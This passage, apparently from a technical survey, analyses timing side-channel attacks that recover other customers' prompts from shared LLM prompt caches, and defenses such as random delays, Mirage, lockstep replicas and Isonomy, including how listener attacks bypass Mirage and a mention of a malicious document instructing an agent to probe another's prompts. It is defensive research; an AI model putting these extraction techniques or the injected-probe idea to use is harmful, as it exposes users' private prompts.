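If attackers can observe the queue, a service might add a random delay to every response, including theirs. Addagada simulated a server on which a cache hit took 5 milliseconds and a miss took 50, then added random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The noise cut the success rate of a simulated PromptPeek attack from 100 percent to less than 1 percent. A simulated attack that checked directly whether text was in the cache still succeeded every time, and Addagada relies on salts for protection.

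Noise of that size hardly affects the listeners. When Sun and Xiao added it to their recorded measurements, the advantage stayed above 0.98 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more. It fell to 0.67 only for a 256-token hit whose listeners were not sized to fill whole steps.

Their theorem explains why. Let s be the shift, the time by which a hit brings the listeners forward. The attacker places k listeners in the step before the probe's and k in the step after, and compares the average arrival times of the two groups. If the random delays follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the engine's own noise is negligible, the advantage is at least

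2Φ(s / (2σ√(2/k))) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a shift of one step, 156 milliseconds, with σ at 20 milliseconds and a single listener on each side, this is 0.994. More listeners make the attack stronger.

Attackers also defeated random padding of web pages by averaging, although they had to repeat the request. A prompt probe cannot be repeated, but one burst gives the attacker many readings.

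The attacker can also adapt the trick of keeping the shortest response. Suppose the delays follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, so short delays are common and long ones rare. Comparing the earliest response in each group gives an advantage of at least

1 − e^(−ks/(2μ)).

With eight listeners on each side, the mean delay has to be about 38 times the shift to bring this bound down to 0.1. An attacker who averaged the listeners' times did less well in the recorded data, but the mean delay still had to be 9 to 16 times the shift. A 1,024-token hit saves about 69 milliseconds, so every response would have to be delayed by roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds on average, far longer than the time the cache saves.

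Rounding response times up to fixed intervals doesn't solve the problem either. An attacker who knows when steps end can size a listener so that its answer is ready just before an interval ends on a hit and just after on a miss. The theorem assumes that each response is delayed independently. Sun and Xiao leave open whether some correlated delays, such as delaying all later responses by the same amount, would do better.

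### Mirage: delaying answers after repeated probing

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) delays only requests that look like part of an attack. Recovering an unknown text takes many guesses that begin with the same known prefix, so the system counts the different continuations that follow each sensitive prefix.

1. The provider marks the prefixes that may be followed by private text. It can mark everything sent to a particular service by default.
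2. For each marked prefix, Mirage keeps a separate score for each logged-in user. Anonymous users share one score. Every new continuation adds one point, exact repeats add nothing, and the score shrinks by 0.5 percent a second.
3. While the score is at most one, answers leave as soon as they are ready, so the first continuation is not delayed.
4. Above one, Mirage holds the first token until a time based on the slowest 3 percent of recent misses, plus a safety margin. It delays the rest of the answer by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens stay natural.

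After two quick probes, the score takes about 138 seconds to return to one. Mirage also shuffles the responses to probes that share a prefix, so PromptPeek can no longer use the order of replies as a signal.

Yan and Zhang tested Mirage on SGLang with the server processing one request at a time, which makes timing differences clearest. On a 14-billion-parameter model, Song and colleagues' attack recovered its target 92.4 percent of the time without protection and 0.2 percent with Mirage. The success rate of Zheng and colleagues' attack fell from 59.4 to 0.4 percent, and that of an attack based on the order of replies fell from 68.8 percent to zero.

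Only the gateway in front of the processor delays answers, so the processor never waits. When 64 customers shared a sensitive prefix on a nearly full server, the typical time to first token was 611 milliseconds with Mirage, 542 without protection and 1,858 with a separate cache for each customer.

Once a prefix is above the threshold, Mirage guarantees that an attacker can learn only a small remaining difference between delayed hits and real misses from the probe's own response, including the gaps between tokens. Yan and Zhang estimated this difference at 0.06 from a classifier that scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that used the gaps between tokens, or the whole response, scored up to 0.63 on the larger model. The same conversion would put the difference at 0.26, so the protection may be weaker than the main estimate suggests.

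The undelayed first continuation also permits membership tests, because someone who already suspects a particular text needs only one probe to check it. An attacker with several logged-in accounts gets one undelayed probe from each. Yan and Zhang argue that one guess is harmless because it can hardly reveal a long unknown text, but this applies to extraction, not to membership tests. Mirage can delay the first continuation too, but in Yan and Zhang's tests an ordinary customer's cache hit then took 417 milliseconds instead of 149.

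Mirage's threat model includes the queue effect, but its guarantee does not cover it. The listener attack requires only what the threat model already allows, which is that an attacker can open several accounts, send carefully timed batches and observe the full timing of their own requests. The proof, however, covers only what a probe's own response reveals. Mirage leaves the scheduler unchanged, so a hit still moves the queue forward, and it does not delay ordinary public requests, which an attacker could use as listeners. On SGLang, the engine on which Mirage runs, listeners detected hits with an advantage of 0.957 to 0.983, even when the probe's own timing was hidden. Nobody has published the same test against Mirage. *Isonomy* reports a replay of Mirage that measured only the probe's own delay. The replay found no leak, but delaying every prefix added an average of 1.60 seconds per request.

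### A benefit is also a signal

These defenses try to give customers the benefits of a shared cache without revealing anything about each other's text. Sun and Xiao prove that these two goals conflict. Any benefit a customer gets from other people's text must be observable, such as a faster answer or a lower bill, so an attacker could observe it too.

Their theorem limits the gain from a text x that k other accounts send. It has four premises.

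- **The customer who benefits stays within the attacker's rate limits.** The proof treats this customer as a possible attacker, which works only if the security requirement already covers everything such a customer can do.
- **The k other accounts meet the conditions for victims.** Nobody else uses their accounts, their answers have fixed lengths, and their later requests don't depend on what the answers say.
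- **No membership test has an advantage greater than ε.** This must hold for all traffic conditions, including an idle server, and for everything the attacker observes after the probe.
- **The benefit has a limited range R.** For delays, a timeout provides the limit.

The proof replaces x with fresh random text in one account's requests at a time. Each replacement is the same change as the one between the hit world and the miss world, so it can alter what the customer observes by at most ε. After k replacements, nobody else is sending x and the customer can't benefit from it. The total change in the distribution is at most kε, and so the average benefit is at most

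R × k × ε.

Suppose the leakage is 0.01, five other accounts send the text, and a timeout caps the delay at 2,000 milliseconds. The other accounts can then change the customer's mean delay by at most 2,000 × 5 × 0.01 = 100 milliseconds. A hit on 4,096 tokens saves about 300 milliseconds on an L40S, so no mechanism that meets this leakage limit can give the customer more than a third of that saving on average. If the leakage is 0.001, the maximum change in mean delay is 10 milliseconds. With zero leakage, customers gain nothing from text that only others have sent, though they still gain from their own earlier requests.

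The limit does not depend on how the provider identifies its customers, so better detection of linked accounts cannot raise it. It grows with the number of accounts. With 100 accounts and a leakage of 0.01, the limit reaches the full 2,000 milliseconds and no longer restricts anything. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a large benefit from instructions that thousands of customers send, though it doesn't provide a way to achieve one. Armknecht and colleagues' trade-off for cloud storage was similar, since hiding a file added little overhead per customer when many people stored it.

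Sun and Xiao leave open the possibility that a provider could get around the theorem by giving the benefit to customers whose limits exceed the attacker's while hiding it from everyone else.

### Letting only the provider save

The provider can still prevent all leakage by keeping the whole saving, as in server-side deduplication for cloud storage and VUsion for merged memory.

For language models, Sun and Xiao describe a lockstep replica, a simulation of the engine's scheduler that runs alongside the real one.

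1. The replica receives the same requests but treats every hit on another customer's text as a miss. It still counts hits on a customer's own text.
2. It gives each step a fixed duration, long enough for the full computation.
3. The real engine processes the same groups of requests but skips the tokens it finds in other customers' cached text. It then waits for the replica's step to end.
4. The service sends every answer, refusal, usage report and bill at the time the replica sets.

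The replica uses the lengths, settings and arrival times of requests, but no information about matches between customers. Its schedule is therefore the same whether the probe hits or misses, for the probe and for every listener.

The proof covers one instance. It also assumes that every real step finishes within its allotted time, that the service releases answers exactly on schedule, and that each answer depends only on its own request. Current engines don't ensure the last condition, because the choice of requests processed together can slightly change the numerical results.

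Exact timing is hard to achieve. Sun and Xiao ran a small test that repeated a model's main calculations and released the results at fixed deadlines. The processor ran faster after the rest that a hit allows, so it missed fewer deadlines. The advantage in detecting hits was 0.98 with no safety margin and 0.55 with a 2 percent margin. A 5 percent margin hid the hits in the first run. When they repeated the test, they could still detect hits at margins of 3, 5 and 7 percent, though not at 4, with advantages of 0.19 to 0.57. This leak came from the release timer, which overshot its deadlines by an amount that varied with how long the processor had rested. The variation averaged only about 10 microseconds.

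The safety margins also use up the server's time. The provider does not know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to allow for the longest plausible time in every step that might contain a hit, whether or not one occurs. Sun and Xiao prove that designs that only pause work or hold back answers can't avoid this loss when the server's queue is always full and the provider knows step durations only approximately.

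In their illustration, every step might contain a hit, and the uncertainty ranges from 0.13 to 16 percent of a step. After 0.4 to 50 seconds, the pauses have taken as much time as one 1,024-token hit saves, and they keep accumulating. The saving takes the form of short idle periods on the processor, which the provider can use to save energy or to do work of its own that never delays a customer's answer.

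### Using the saved time for other customers

*Isonomy*, the follow-up paper's system, makes better use of the time that cache hits save by accepting a weaker guarantee. It disguises a hit only in the timing, reported usage and bill of the request that hits, so other requests may run sooner because of it. Sun and Xiao intend the design for services where customers can't detect one another's work, the condition they tested on the three commercial services.

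For each request, *Isonomy* works out when the first token would have been ready if every cache hit on other users' text had been a miss. In its prediction mode, it estimates this time from the queue and holds the answer until then, with a small random adjustment. In its execution mode, it reserves the skipped work's place in the queue and fills it with tokens from other waiting requests, or with meaningless tokens if no suitable request is waiting, so that the timing still matches.

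A service with several instances also has to hide where it sent the request. A hit normally goes to the instance that holds the text and a miss to the least busy one, and the two queues differ in length. Sun and Xiao tested a defense that disguised hits only within an instance. When a second, empty instance joined, the upper limit on a single probe's advantage was 0.433. *Isonomy* bases its timing on the instance that would have handled a miss. In its prediction mode, the limit was 0.074, within measurement noise.

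The prediction mode kept 98 percent of the throughput of an unprotected shared cache on two test workloads. Separate caches for each account kept 95 percent on one workload and 80 percent on the other, where more text matched between accounts. *Isonomy* also protects requests within an account from one another. This matters when software agents share a company's credentials, since a malicious document could instruct one agent to probe for another's prompts. In the execution mode, throughput fell to about half that of the unprotected cache. A request that fills a reserved place must compute its whole prompt, including text it could have taken from the cache. In a test on two instances, filler made up another 18 percent of all tokens computed.

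Customers who hit the cache don't get faster answers. In one test, the prediction mode delayed their first tokens by 340 milliseconds on average. They also pay full price, because a discount would reveal the hit. They benefit from shorter queues when the service is busy, as does everyone else. This is consistent with the theorem, since many customers can each shorten the queue a little without any one of them being detectable.

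*Isonomy* does not hide the queue effect if customers can detect one another's work, as they could on the small servers where the listener attack succeeded. Before turning on a shared cache, an operator can check for this by testing whether listeners notice a long prompt of fresh text, which doesn't require a cache hit.
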